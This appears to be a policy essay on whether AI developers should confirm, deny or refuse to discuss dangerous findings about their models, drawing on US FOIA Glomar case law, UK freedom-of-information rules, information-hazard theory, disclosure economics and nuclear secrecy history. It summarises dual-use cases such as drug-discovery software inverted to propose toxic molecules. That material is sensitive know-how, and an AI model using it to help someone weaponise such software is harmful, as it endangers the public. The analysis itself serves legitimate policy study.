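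The NSA relied on Exemption 3, because section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 provides that no law shall require the agency to disclose its functions or any information about its activities. Congress had already decided that revealing the NSA's activities was potentially harmful, so the agency had to show only that an answer would reveal an activity, not that it would harm national security.

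In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, the NSA explained its refusal in an affidavit by one of its officials, Diane Janosek. The government uses commercial technology, so the NSA looks for weaknesses in it and may act on any that threaten government systems. If the NSA said whether it had communicated with Google, people might learn whether it had investigated the attack on Google, whether it thought government systems were at risk, and whether it had acted. Judge Brown (2012) found the affidavit sufficiently detailed.

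EPIC replied that an unsolicited message from Google would be Google's activity and not the NSA's. Brown thought it did not matter who had made contact, because having the message would show that the NSA and Google had interacted. She added that companies might hesitate to approach the agency if a records request could reveal that they had done so. EPIC also argued that protecting computers needs less secrecy than spying, but section 6 makes no such distinction. Neither the press reports nor a former NSA director's remark that such collaboration was "inevitable" counted as an official acknowledgment. The NSA's published advice on Gmail's security settings did not reveal whether the agency had been in touch with Google.

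Finally, EPIC argued that the NSA should at least have searched its files and separated anything it could release. Brown held that the NSA did not have to, because it would give the same answer whatever it found. The D.C. Circuit reaffirmed this rule in an opinion by Judge Millett (2025), as the Yale Journal on Regulation noted. In that case, six intelligence agencies had refused to say whether they had records about surveillance of 48 current and former members of Congress.

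If a developer tells the NSA that its model has found a flaw in widely used encryption, the NSA can very probably refuse to say whether it received the report. It could refuse even if the developer had announced the report publicly, because a company's announcement doesn't count as the agency's acknowledgment. Anthropic and OpenAI made such an announcement in December 2026, when they said they had informed the US government. The right to refuse is the agency's, and nothing in the decision stopped Google from discussing its own dealings with the NSA.

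The precedent is also narrower than it looks because it depends heavily on section 6. The Commerce Department, for example, has no such statute, so it would have to show that another exemption, perhaps the one for confidential business information, covers the mere fact that a developer had sent it a report. Brown's worry about discouraging companies would help its case, but she cited no evidence for it, and Google had voluntarily announced that it was working with the authorities.

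An agency can also defend a refusal about cyber capabilities under Exemption 1, but it must then explain the harm. The Department of Justice's summary of a 2015 decision, *Freedom Watch, Inc. v. NSA*, describes a request about a leak concerning cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. The Defense Department persuaded the court that confirming or denying that it had records could reveal whether it carried out such attacks, and so give insight into its capabilities. This is closer than the Google case to a developer's decision about whether to confirm what a model can do.

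### Private review and deference

Judges can check some secrecy claims by reviewing the evidence privately, or *in camera*. The trial judge in the Military Audit Project's case read eight classified affidavits and heard secret testimony from unnamed witnesses, then dismissed the case "for reasons stated in camera". The appeals court objected that the group could hardly appeal reasons it had never seen, and the court itself disclosed the outline of the ruling. Private review lets a judge test whether an agency is telling the truth, but the requester cannot point out what the judge has missed.

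The government sometimes resists giving facts even to a judge in private. In September 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a secret legal memo about lethal strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs might be privileged. But the privilege could lapse if officials had circulated the memo too widely, so he ordered the government to tell him privately who had received it. The government objected that this would violate the separation of powers. In October Engelmayer (2026) rejected that argument as "baseless" in *American Civil Liberties Union v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The memo's existence was not secret, because officials had already discussed it in public. But a judge's power to check the facts behind a secrecy claim matters at least as much when an agency refuses to say whether a record exists.

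Critics say that judges rarely scrutinize these refusals closely enough. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* calls the Glomar response a "tempting opportunity for abuse", because it lets an agency defeat a request without justifying the withholding of any particular document, and says that the CIA uses it increasingly often. The ACLU of D.C. helped represent the requester, so it is not neutral. James Connell, a lawyer for a Guantánamo detainee, had asked about the CIA's control of part of the prison there. The CIA released three documents, withheld a fourth, and refused to confirm or deny any classified or otherwise unacknowledged connection with the subject. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2024, although the ACLU's *Appeals Court Allows CIA to Continue Abusing Glomar Responses to Evade Accountability* says that "reams of evidence", including a Senate report on torture, showed that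 the CIA had some control.

Connell then asked the Supreme Court to decide what evidence judges may consider. His petition, the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), claimed that the federal appeals court in New York weighs any relevant evidence that records exist, while the D.C. Circuit considers only whether the agency has officially acknowledged them. The difference matters when strong evidence comes from someone other than the agency, as it often does.

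The case for deference is that judges know less than intelligence officials about what an adversary could do with an answer. When Congress strengthened the Act in 1974, it recognised that the departments responsible for defence and foreign policy have "unique insights" into the harm a disclosure might do. Any prediction of harm is partly speculative, and an agency that had to prove it in detail might give away the secret. In the Khashoggi case, Katsas therefore held that an agency need not show that an answer "would" do harm, only that it could reasonably be expected to do so.

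These are good reasons to listen to an agency, but they don't explain why plausibility should be enough. An agency can usually argue plausibly that either answer would cause harm, since confirming or denying that records exist would show an adversary what the agency can or can't do. In the drone case, a court rejected the agency's refusal, but only after the president, his adviser and the agency's director had all spoken publicly about drones. Nobody can say how many other refusals protected nothing, because a successful refusal hides the evidence needed to judge it.

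### The public interest in the UK

A US judge who finds the harm from answering plausible under Exemption 1, which covers national security, does not weigh it against the public interest in an answer. US law weighs the public interest mainly where personal privacy is at stake. Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, by contrast, a public authority must normally tell a requester whether it holds the information. Under many of the exemptions, including the one for national security, it may refuse to say only if the public interest in refusing outweighs the public interest in answering.

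Suppose someone asks whether the UK AI Security Institute has found that a model can break a particular cipher. The institute belongs to a government department covered by the Act. If the department cited national security as its reason for refusing to say, it would have to weigh how much an answer might help attackers against its value to the people and businesses who depend on the cipher. The more they could do to protect themselves, the stronger the case for answering. A requester who disagreed with the outcome could complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

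The UK test is weaker in cases involving intelligence or national security. The Act doesn't cover the intelligence agencies, and a department need not weigh the public interest if its answer would disclose information from or about them. That could easily apply to the cipher, since the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the government on such flaws, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A minister can also certify that national security requires a refusal, and the tribunal can overturn the certificate only if the minister lacked reasonable grounds. The UK rule is therefore more useful as a model for reasoning about refusals than as evidence that such reasoning leads to more disclosure.

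### What a private company could borrow

The US Act covers only federal agencies, so it does not bind or protect private developers. If another law requires a company to report an incident to a regulator or a risk to its investors, the company cannot cite *Phillippi* to avoid reporting it. Developers can choose to follow the courts' requirements, but some of those requirements suit them better than others.

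The most useful requirement is that the agency must explain publicly, in as much detail as it safely can, why it can't reveal whether the records exist. The spokesperson who would "neither confirm nor deny findings about models we have not released" gave no reason. To meet the *Phillippi* standard, the company would have to explain how just answering yes or no about water utilities could help an attacker.

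The rule on official acknowledgment also applies by analogy to AI developers. If the company's chief executive had told a conference that the model could break into control systems, the press office could not credibly keep refusing to say whether such a finding existed, though it could still withhold the method. An anonymous employee's account would not have the same effect. A developer could also copy the "no number, no list" response by admitting that it had serious findings about an unreleased model without saying how many or what kind.

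Deference is harder to justify for an AI developer than for an agency. Judges defer to intelligence agencies partly because the law makes those agencies responsible for national security and limits what they may keep secret. A developer may know as much about its own models as the CIA does about its sources, but it decides for itself what to keep secret, can profit from some of that secrecy, and has no judge reading its sealed evidence. A developer's merely plausible account of harm should therefore count for less than an agency's.

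Developers also have no good reason to copy the rule that an agency need not search for records before refusing to say whether they exist. The NSA could skip the search because the result would not have changed its answer to EPIC. A developer needs to know what its model can do whether or not it tells anyone, so it still has to run the tests before refusing to discuss them.

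## When is it harmful to reveal only that a finding exists?

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), catalogues ways that true information can cause harm. Five of its categories bear on whether a bare yes or no could help an attacker.

### Five kinds of information hazard

A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb. In the water utility case, that data would be the list of commands that opened the control system.

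An *idea hazard* does not depend on such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared physicist needs to work out the rest. He adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it and succeed.

An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea, even one that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary who learns which ones defenders fear most has fewer to search through. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases. Japan saw countries renounce biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, concluded that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. Al-Qaeda started a biological weapons programme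 because Americans were so worried about bioterrorism.

A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can imitate, such as a bad role model or a rival firm's way of organising its work. If a developer described how it divided the search for a flaw among a thousand copies of a model, another group could use the same arrangement without knowing what the search found.

A *signalling hazard* comes from what a statement or action reveals about the person behind it. Bostrom gives the example of able academics who avoid topics that attract crackpots because colleagues might take them for crackpots too, which leaves important questions unstudied. A developer that announces its model has a dangerous ability also reveals that the model is worth stealing.

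Revealing only that a finding exists discloses no dangerous data, provided the question was general enough. It can still create an idea hazard, by showing that something is possible, and an attention hazard, by showing where to look. It also signals something about the developer. It provides a template only if the developer adds how it got the result, but even a brief explanation such as "our model found this during testing" does so, because it suggests using another strong model on the same target.

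Identifying a hazard is not enough to justify a refusal. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, and thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard. He also noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

### How a bare yes changes what people do

Suppose a hostile intelligence agency is considering a year-long search for a flaw in a particular cipher. It thinks the search has a 10% chance of success and would cost $10 million, and it values a flaw at $50 million. The expected payoff is $5 million, which is less than the cost, so the agency doesn't start. Then a developer confirms that its model has found a flaw in that cipher. The agency has learned nothing about the method, but it now puts its chance of success at 60%. That raises the expected payoff to $30 million, so it starts the search. It is also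 less likely to give up after three months of failure, which it might otherwise have taken as a sign that there was no flaw to find.

The effect would be much weaker if the developer said only that its model had found a flaw in some cipher, because the agency would still have to choose among many. Reassurances can narrow that choice. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) named no algorithm when they announced their cryptography findings, but they said the weaknesses were mathematical and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards. Defenders needed to know this, but it also helped attackers narrow their search.

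Few attackers can do much if they learn only that a finding exists. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observe that published research most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Confirmation alone gives these attackers nothing to apply. It helps those who could make the discovery but have not tried or have given up. These people are probably few and mostly work for governments or well-funded laboratories.

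AI may be making that group larger. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026), a mailing-list discussion among open-source developers, one participant argued that any language model will give a similar result to anyone else who asks a similar question. This is surely too strong as a general rule, since models differ greatly. But where it holds, someone with little skill and a good model may only need to know what to ask.

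The same confirmation can also prompt defenders to act. Replacing a cipher throughout a bank is expensive, and managers who think a flaw unlikely will keep putting it off. After their own findings, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their plans to replace their encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They could recommend that others hurry too, without publishing their methods, because a replacement without the same weaknesses was already available. This was post-quantum cryptography, a set of encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

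A warning is less useful when defenders have no replacement for the vulnerable system. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003. Building owners could fix it only by giving up master keys, which was costly. A warning is also redundant if defenders already know about the danger. It takes effect slowly if millions of people must each act on it.

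Revealing only that a finding exists can be harmful when defenders need the details to respond. In 2013 scientists announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment existed. The announcement alarmed outsiders, who could neither check the claim nor act on it. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence left fewer groups able to develop a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the earlier findings, including the claim that existing antitoxins did not work.

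### Weighing attackers against defenders

An illustrative calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of reproducing the result and causing 100 units of harm if the developer stays silent. The expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the developer confirms that the finding exists, the chance rises to 8%, but defenders take precautions that reduce the harm by a fraction *d*. The expected harm is then 0.08 × 100 × (1 − *d*) = 8(1 − *d*).

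Revealing the finding's existence is better if 8(1 − *d*) is less than 5, which means defences must cut the harm by more than 37.5%. If they halve it, confirming the finding lowers the expected harm from 5 to 4. If they cut it by only a quarter, confirming raises the expected harm to 6. If no defence exists, confirming raises it to 8.

Whether confirming a finding is more harmful than staying silent depends on the proportion by which confirmation raises an attacker's chance of success, and on how much defences reduce the harm. If confirmation doubled that chance, defences would have to cut the harm by more than half for confirmation to be the less harmful choice. This holds whatever the size of the potential harm, so a more dangerous finding is not for that reason alone a better candidate for silence, although a wrong decision about it would do more damage.

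The developer can also warn defenders privately, which makes public confirmation harder to justify. Suppose private warnings cut the harm by 20% and leave the attacker's chance at 5%. The expected harm falls to 4, and a public confirmation would have to cut the harm by more than 50% to do better. Private warnings work well for a flaw in one company's product but badly for a flaw in a cipher that every bank and hospital uses, because the developer cannot privately warn all of them, and a leak becomes more likely as it tells more people.

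The calculation leaves out benefits of openness other than stopping attacks, such as public control over research, which Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude from their framework. It also assumes that silence reveals nothing, which is true only if the developer also stays silent when it has found nothing.

For a real finding, all these numbers would be guesses. That uncertainty gives some support to silence, because a developer can announce the finding later but cannot take back an announcement. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* made a similar point about biology in 2018, warning that one well-meaning scientist is enough to release a hazard irretrievably. The scientist may do so before anyone else has considered the risk. One of the researchers behind the H5N1 bird flu papers, for example, presented the work at a conference before a US advisory board recommended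 against publication. But waiting can also do harm, because defenders who don't know about a finding aren't preparing for it.

### The toxic molecules of 2022

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, announced an alarming AI result and withheld the details. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had invited the company to speak about how drug-discovery AI could be misused. The company's software, MegaSyn, generated new molecules and normally gave lower scores to those predicted to be toxic. The researchers reversed the scoring to favor toxicity. In under six hours, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

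Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported this in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They showed the reviewers details of the method that they withheld from readers. Ekins, the company's chief executive, recalled in a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that the editor and reviewers cut further details after the authors had censored themselves.

Urbina told The Verge that the team had debated whether to publish. They did not want to give anyone the idea, but they had found nobody discussing the danger, and they believed an adversary might already have thought of it or soon would. What they left out probably gave limited protection, since by Urbina's account someone with programming and machine-learning skills could build something similar in a weekend from free material. The main hazard was the idea, and the researchers could hardly announce the result without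 revealing it, because anyone who learns that drug-design software can be made to look for poisons also learns roughly how to do it.

Critics doubted that the result was new or very dangerous. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that nearly everyone in the field already knew that software for avoiding toxic molecules could be used to find them. The software also could not determine whether a molecule was practical to manufacture and stable enough to use, as a weapon must be, and existing nerve agents are already lethal enough. He worried that headlines about killer molecules would lead to regulation that hindered honest researchers without stopping anyone else.

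Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quoted experts on several sides. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence, said past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice, and she thought regulation could be premature. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, said in effect that generating so many candidates so quickly could still help someone make a weapon faster. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe approved of the team's decision to stop once it had demonstrated the threat. The researchers never made or tested any of the molecules, so *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes that they showed how easily someone can redirect such software but did not show that the molecules it proposed were toxic.

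Von Csefalvay's objections have different implications for disclosure. If specialists already knew the trick, announcing it gave capable attackers little help, and even a small benefit to defenders could have justified the announcement. If the practical threat was very low, defenders had little to prevent, and the publicity may have done more harm than good.

The announcement reached people who could act on it. Ekins lists a White House briefing in March 2022, invitations to address arms-control experts, and a telephone call from the FBI. This attention doesn't show that anyone became safer, and Ekins himself still asks whether the publication should have happened. Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, responded to the authors' admission that they had been naive by arguing that better training alone would not be enough, because whether anyone asks how a tool could be misused also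 depends on institutions, money and politics, not just on scientists' good intentions.

Later work gives another reason to doubt that leaving out sensitive information is enough. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) tested ways to share chemical data while preventing models from making accurate predictions about a sensitive part of it. Removing that part did not work, because the models could extrapolate from the rest. Adding deliberate errors to the sensitive part worked better. The aim was to hinder individuals and small groups, since a state might be able to rebuild the data itself.

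### If others will find it anyway

Urbina's team published partly because it expected somebody else to have the same idea. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a researcher should consider whether attackers could make the discovery unaided, but they reject the argument that publication is harmless because another researcher will soon publish anyway. They would have each researcher ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt it. They published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, but publishing it also helped make OpenAI's caution futile.

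The largest AI developers are few enough to agree on what to reveal, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their joint statement. They therefore have less reason than an individual scientist might to object that nobody else will follow the rule.

The clearest evidence that attackers could find the same things unaided comes from software bugs. Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, reported that the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most were correct, and every day the list received duplicate reports of bugs from different people using AI tools, which had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another maintainer, said that duplicates were arriving within the few days it took to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according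 to Tom's Hardware.

These bugs were in public code that many people were searching with publicly available tools. A finding by an unreleased model may stay exclusive for longer, at least until rivals have equally strong models. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses within the same few months, which suggests that such a lead can be short. But they did not say whether the weaknesses were the same, and few attackers have comparable resources.

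Even a short delay can help if defenders use it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker would find a flaw in six months unaided, or in four months after hearing that it exists. Defenders need twelve months to replace the vulnerable system, and they won't start until the attack comes unless someone warns them.

| Developer's choice | Attack becomes possible | Replacement finished | Time exposed |
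|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Warns all defenders privately | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Confirms the finding publicly | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months |

In this example, staying silent in public delays the attacker by two months, but telling nobody also delays the defenders by six. Private warnings give the best result if they reach every defender. If they reach only half, the average exposure is nine months, which is longer than after a public confirmation. Private warnings are better than public confirmation only if they reach more than two-thirds of the defenders.

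If the attacker needed two years without a public confirmation and sixteen months with one, the defenders would finish the replacement in time whether they were warned publicly or privately, so keeping the finding's existence from the public would not help them. But if no replacement were possible, a public confirmation would only bring the attack forward, and delaying the attack by even two months would be a reason to stay silent.

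## Why does silence give the answer away unless it is used consistently?

A developer that refuses to answer only when it has something to hide effectively confirms the finding. If listeners know it would have denied the rumour had its tests found nothing, they can infer from its refusal that the rumour is true.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose reporters ask a developer whether its tests found a particular dangerous ability in each of 100 models, and they expect about ten findings. The developer never lies and never confirms a finding, so it refuses to answer whenever its tests found the ability. How much a refusal reveals then depends on how the developer responds about the other 90 or so models, where it found nothing.

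| Share of clean cases in which it denies | Models cleared | Models it refuses to discuss | Chance that a refusal hides a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 10 | 100% |
| 80% | 72 | 28 | 36% |
| 50% | 45 | 55 | 18% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10% |

In the second row, the developer refuses in 18 clean cases as well as the 10 with findings, so 10 of its 28 refusals conceal a finding. In the last row, it always refuses, so the reporters' estimate of the chance of a finding stays at the original 10%.

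These figures come from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If *p* is the chance of a finding before anyone asks, and *r* is the share of clean cases in which the developer refuses, then the chance of a finding after a refusal is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*). With *p* at 10%, a developer must refuse in about 63% of clean cases to keep listeners' estimates below 15%.

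If a developer confirms some findings, its refusals reveal less about the others. If the developer in the second row confirmed five of its ten findings, only 5 of its 23 refusals, or about 22%, would hide a finding. But this doesn't help a developer that denies every false rumour, because each of its refusals still hides a finding.

Always refusing to answer protects dangerous findings, but it also prevents the developer from reassuring anyone when there is nothing to hide. If 90 of a developer's 100 models are harmless and ten are dangerous, a utility manager who asks whether one of them can break into the pumps gets the same reply in every case. The manager must then either pay for an inspection each time or take the risk.

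Outsiders also can't easily tell which policy a developer follows. A single denial shows that it doesn't always refuse to answer, but a long run of refusals doesn't show that it would refuse when it had found nothing dangerous, because outsiders don't know which cases those were.

The FBI faced a similar problem with search slips, the notes its staff make when they look for records. US law lets the FBI tell a requester that certain very sensitive records, such as an informant's file, do not exist. A suspicious requester could then ask for the search slip, which might reveal the file. The FBI couldn't plausibly deny having a slip, because staff make one for every search. Withholding only the revealing slips would "tip off" the requester, as the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017) puts it, so the FBI tried to solve the problem by withholding all slips from requests for investigative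 files.

A federal judge rejected that policy in 2016. According to the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2016), the court did not doubt that the FBI's problem was real, but held that the law's narrow exclusions did not apply to the everyday handling of requests. Lawfare reported that the following year the judge let the FBI withhold slips case by case, and accepted its refusal in this case because the requester had filed so many requests that the slips might help him piece together protected information. Withholding case by case is fairer to ordinary requesters but conceals less, because someone who has filed only one request may still wonder why a slip is missing.

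### Why safer developers speak up

A developer with a clean result usually wants to publish it, so people may assume that a silent developer has found something dangerous. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. Buyers who hear nothing conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three".

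The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose five developers test their models against simulated water utilities, and the models break into 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the utilities. Customers know these five scores but not which developer got which. If all five developers stay silent, customers expect 40% from each. The developers with 0% and 20% look safer if they publish, so they do. Customers now expect 60% from the remaining three, so the developer with 40% publishes too. That raises the expected score of the last two to 70%, so the developer with 60% also publishes. Only the developer with 80% is still silent, so customers know its score.

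Economists call this process unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". A developer that scored 20% but stayed silent on principle would face this scepticism too, because customers would assume it was the one that scored 80%. It would lose business to protect other developers' secrets, or its own future ones.

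The result depends on customers being able to check what a developer publishes. Grossman contrasts a doctor's class standing at medical school, which a patient can verify, with a claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't. "Our model poses no serious cyber risk" is closer to the second claim. If customers can't check a score, the developer with 80% can claim 0%, so customers learn little from any developer's announcement. Better outside checking therefore makes honest reassurance more valuable but also silence more suspicious.

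Silence gives the answer away only if customers also know that each developer has a result. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom did not explore the case where the buyer can't tell. Dye (1985) did so in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. If investors are unsure whether a manager has any information, silence may mean that there is nothing to report, so they can't distinguish a silent manager with bad news from one with no news.

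Suppose there are also five developers that have not run the test and cannot prove that they haven't. Customers expect 40% from an untested model. If the developers with 60% and 80% stay silent too, the average for the seven silent developers is (5 × 40 + 60 + 80) / 7, or about 49%. Both then look safer than they are, so neither has a reason to publish. The developer with 40% still does better by publishing. The two with higher results can therefore stay silent, but the five that never ran the test look somewhat worse than they should.

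Silence becomes less ambiguous as testing becomes routine, because a silent developer is less likely to be one that hasn't run the test. If only one developer in eleven had not run it, and the other ten were spread evenly over the five scores, those with 60% would publish and customers would expect about 67% from any developer that stayed silent. A developer whose safety policy promises to test every model for a given danger cannot plausibly be silent because it hasn't tested. Dye's condition also creates a bad incentive, since a developer that wants to keep its silence ambiguous can avoid running the test. It would then have no result to hide, but it would not know whether its model was dangerous.

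### Missing sections in system cards

When a developer publishes reassuring results for each model, readers come to expect them, so a missing result suggests a dangerous finding. Suppose a developer's last five system cards each had a section reporting that the model could not break any widely used cipher, and the sixth has no such section. Readers had put the chance that the developer would find a model able to break one at 10%. They think a developer with that finding would omit the section 90% of the time, while one without it would do so only 5% of the time, perhaps because it had retired the test. The omission raises their estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%.

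If developers left sections out for ordinary reasons in 30% of clean cases, the same omission would raise the estimate only to 25%. The patchy reporting that Stein-Perlman criticised therefore also makes a missing result harder to interpret. This is a poor reason for patchy reporting, because a developer can get the same protection by deciding which topics every card will leave out and listing them each time.

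Limited space is another innocent reason for developers to omit results. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts about the product. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A reader of a system card that covers six tests out of 40 should make a similar assumption about the other 34, unless the developer chose the six before it saw the results.

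### The missing papers on nuclear fission

Physicists faced this problem at the start of the Second World War. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried in early 1939 to persuade colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on uranium chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined, and in April it published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

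Szilard's idea succeeded a year later, without government involvement. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee approved the harmless ones and held back the rest, and within weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

The physicists protected at least one important result. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish the measurement. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough.

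But readers could see that papers were missing. Time reported that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy. In the Soviet Union, Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, noticed that American journals had no new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one.

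Flyorov's letter may not have changed much. Soviet spies had also obtained a British report saying that an atomic bomb was feasible, and it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, according to the New York Review of Books's account of research by the historian David Holloway. The episode is good evidence that a sudden silence can reveal a project's existence, but weak evidence that this one sped up the Soviet bomb. The censorship may still have been worthwhile, because the Germans never learned the figure for carbon.

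To hide the project's existence as well, Breit's committee would have needed a steady supply of harmless fission papers to print. An AI developer that starts early has an easier task, because it can leave a topic out of every system card from the first.

### Combining harmless clues

Mosaic inference, in which an observer combines separate clues to work out a secret, threatens developers too. Judge Henderson accepted it as a danger in the Gaitán case. Suppose a developer advertises for three cryptographers, postpones a model's release and replaces its own encryption ahead of schedule. Each of these is three times as likely if the developer has found a way to break a cipher as if it has not. An observer who first put the chance of such a finding at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would triple those odds with each clue. One clue would raise them to 3 to 9, or 25%, and all three would raise them to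 27 to 9, or 75%.

The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. A developer worried about quantum computers might both hire cryptographers and replace its encryption, so those two clues together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Counting them as one lowers the estimate to 50%. People who inferred a code-breaking discovery from the NSA's encryption guidance of December 2026 faced the same difficulty.

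Almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, so the idea can justify withholding almost anything. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) accepts it as a description of how information works but observes that people usually offer it as an argument. According to WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, David Pozen, then a law student, argued in a 2005 article that the theory is especially prone to abuse. He thought it essentially valid, but objected that the government applied it in ways nobody could disprove and wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. A developer that relies on the argument should at least be able to tell an independent reviewer which other facts an attacker would combine with the withheld one, and what the attacker would learn.

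### Warrant canaries

Some companies deliberately use silence to reveal information. A *warrant canary* is a regularly repeated statement that a company has not received a secret government order for its users' data. If an order arrives and forbids the company to mention it, the company drops the statement, and attentive readers infer that it has received one. The practice rests on the legal theory that a government can more easily forbid someone to speak than force them to keep repeating something false, but this theory is largely untested in US courts.

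Reddit, the discussion site, included such a statement in its transparency report for 2014 and left it out of the next one. Its chief executive said he had been advised not to say anything either way. By then, refusing to comment could not restore the uncertainty. A canary works because the company issues a denial whenever it truthfully can, and that policy makes a refusal most revealing. It can also give a false alarm if somebody forgets to renew the statement or a lawyer rewrites the report.

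A developer can accidentally create a canary, a routine denial whose absence gives the answer away. If it announces every quarter that none of its models has reached the highest capability threshold, then once a model does, it must confirm the finding, drop the announcement and let people guess, or lie. Regular denials are harmless if the developer intends to confirm such findings, and they give the public useful reassurance. They are a mistake only on topics where the developer may later want to refuse to confirm or deny.

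### Can a company that markets its models stay consistent?

Government bodies have come close to refusing consistently. After the Second World War, books and magazine articles claimed to explain how to build an atomic bomb. If the US Atomic Energy Commission censored one, it would confirm that the contents were secret, and if it approved one, it would seem to confirm that they were right. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, recounts that "no comment" became the commission's standard reply. Unlike an AI developer, though, the commission did not have to persuade customers that its products were better than a competitor's.

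AI developers have to sell their models, and they talk about them constantly. OpenAI advertised Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and reassured the public that certain models had not attacked Hugging Face. If a company advertises the capabilities its models have and denies the ones they lack, people will read a great deal into "we neither confirm nor deny".

Always refusing to discuss dangerous capabilities is therefore unrealistic for such a company, and it would deprive the public of too much information. A more plausible policy is to refuse every question about whether its models have found unfixed weaknesses in widely used encryption, and answer normally about everything else. The company then couldn't deny such a finding even when a denial would help it, for example by saying "our model did not break RSA" while its share price was falling. Rivals could still make that denial, so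 the policy would be easier to keep if the leading developers adopted it together.

The company would have to define the policy by topic and announce it before running the tests. If it starts refusing questions about encryption the week after an internal discovery, the new policy is a clue that it found something. Staff would also need to know the rule, because if a well-meaning engineer says "no, nothing like that" on social media, the next refusal becomes a hint.

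It is harder for a company to keep its actions consistent than its statements. A company that has found a serious weakness may need to delay a release or replace its own encryption, and it can't reasonably do the same every few months when it has found nothing. If a finding forces the company to act in public, even a perfectly consistent refusal to comment may keep outsiders uncertain for only a few weeks.

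## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

The law requires developers to disclose certain information to regulators, investors and sometimes the public, even when they may refuse to answer a reporter. Most of these duties begin when someone suffers harm, or when the developer releases a model or sells shares. A dangerous capability in an unreleased model may involve none of these events.

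### California, New York and Illinois

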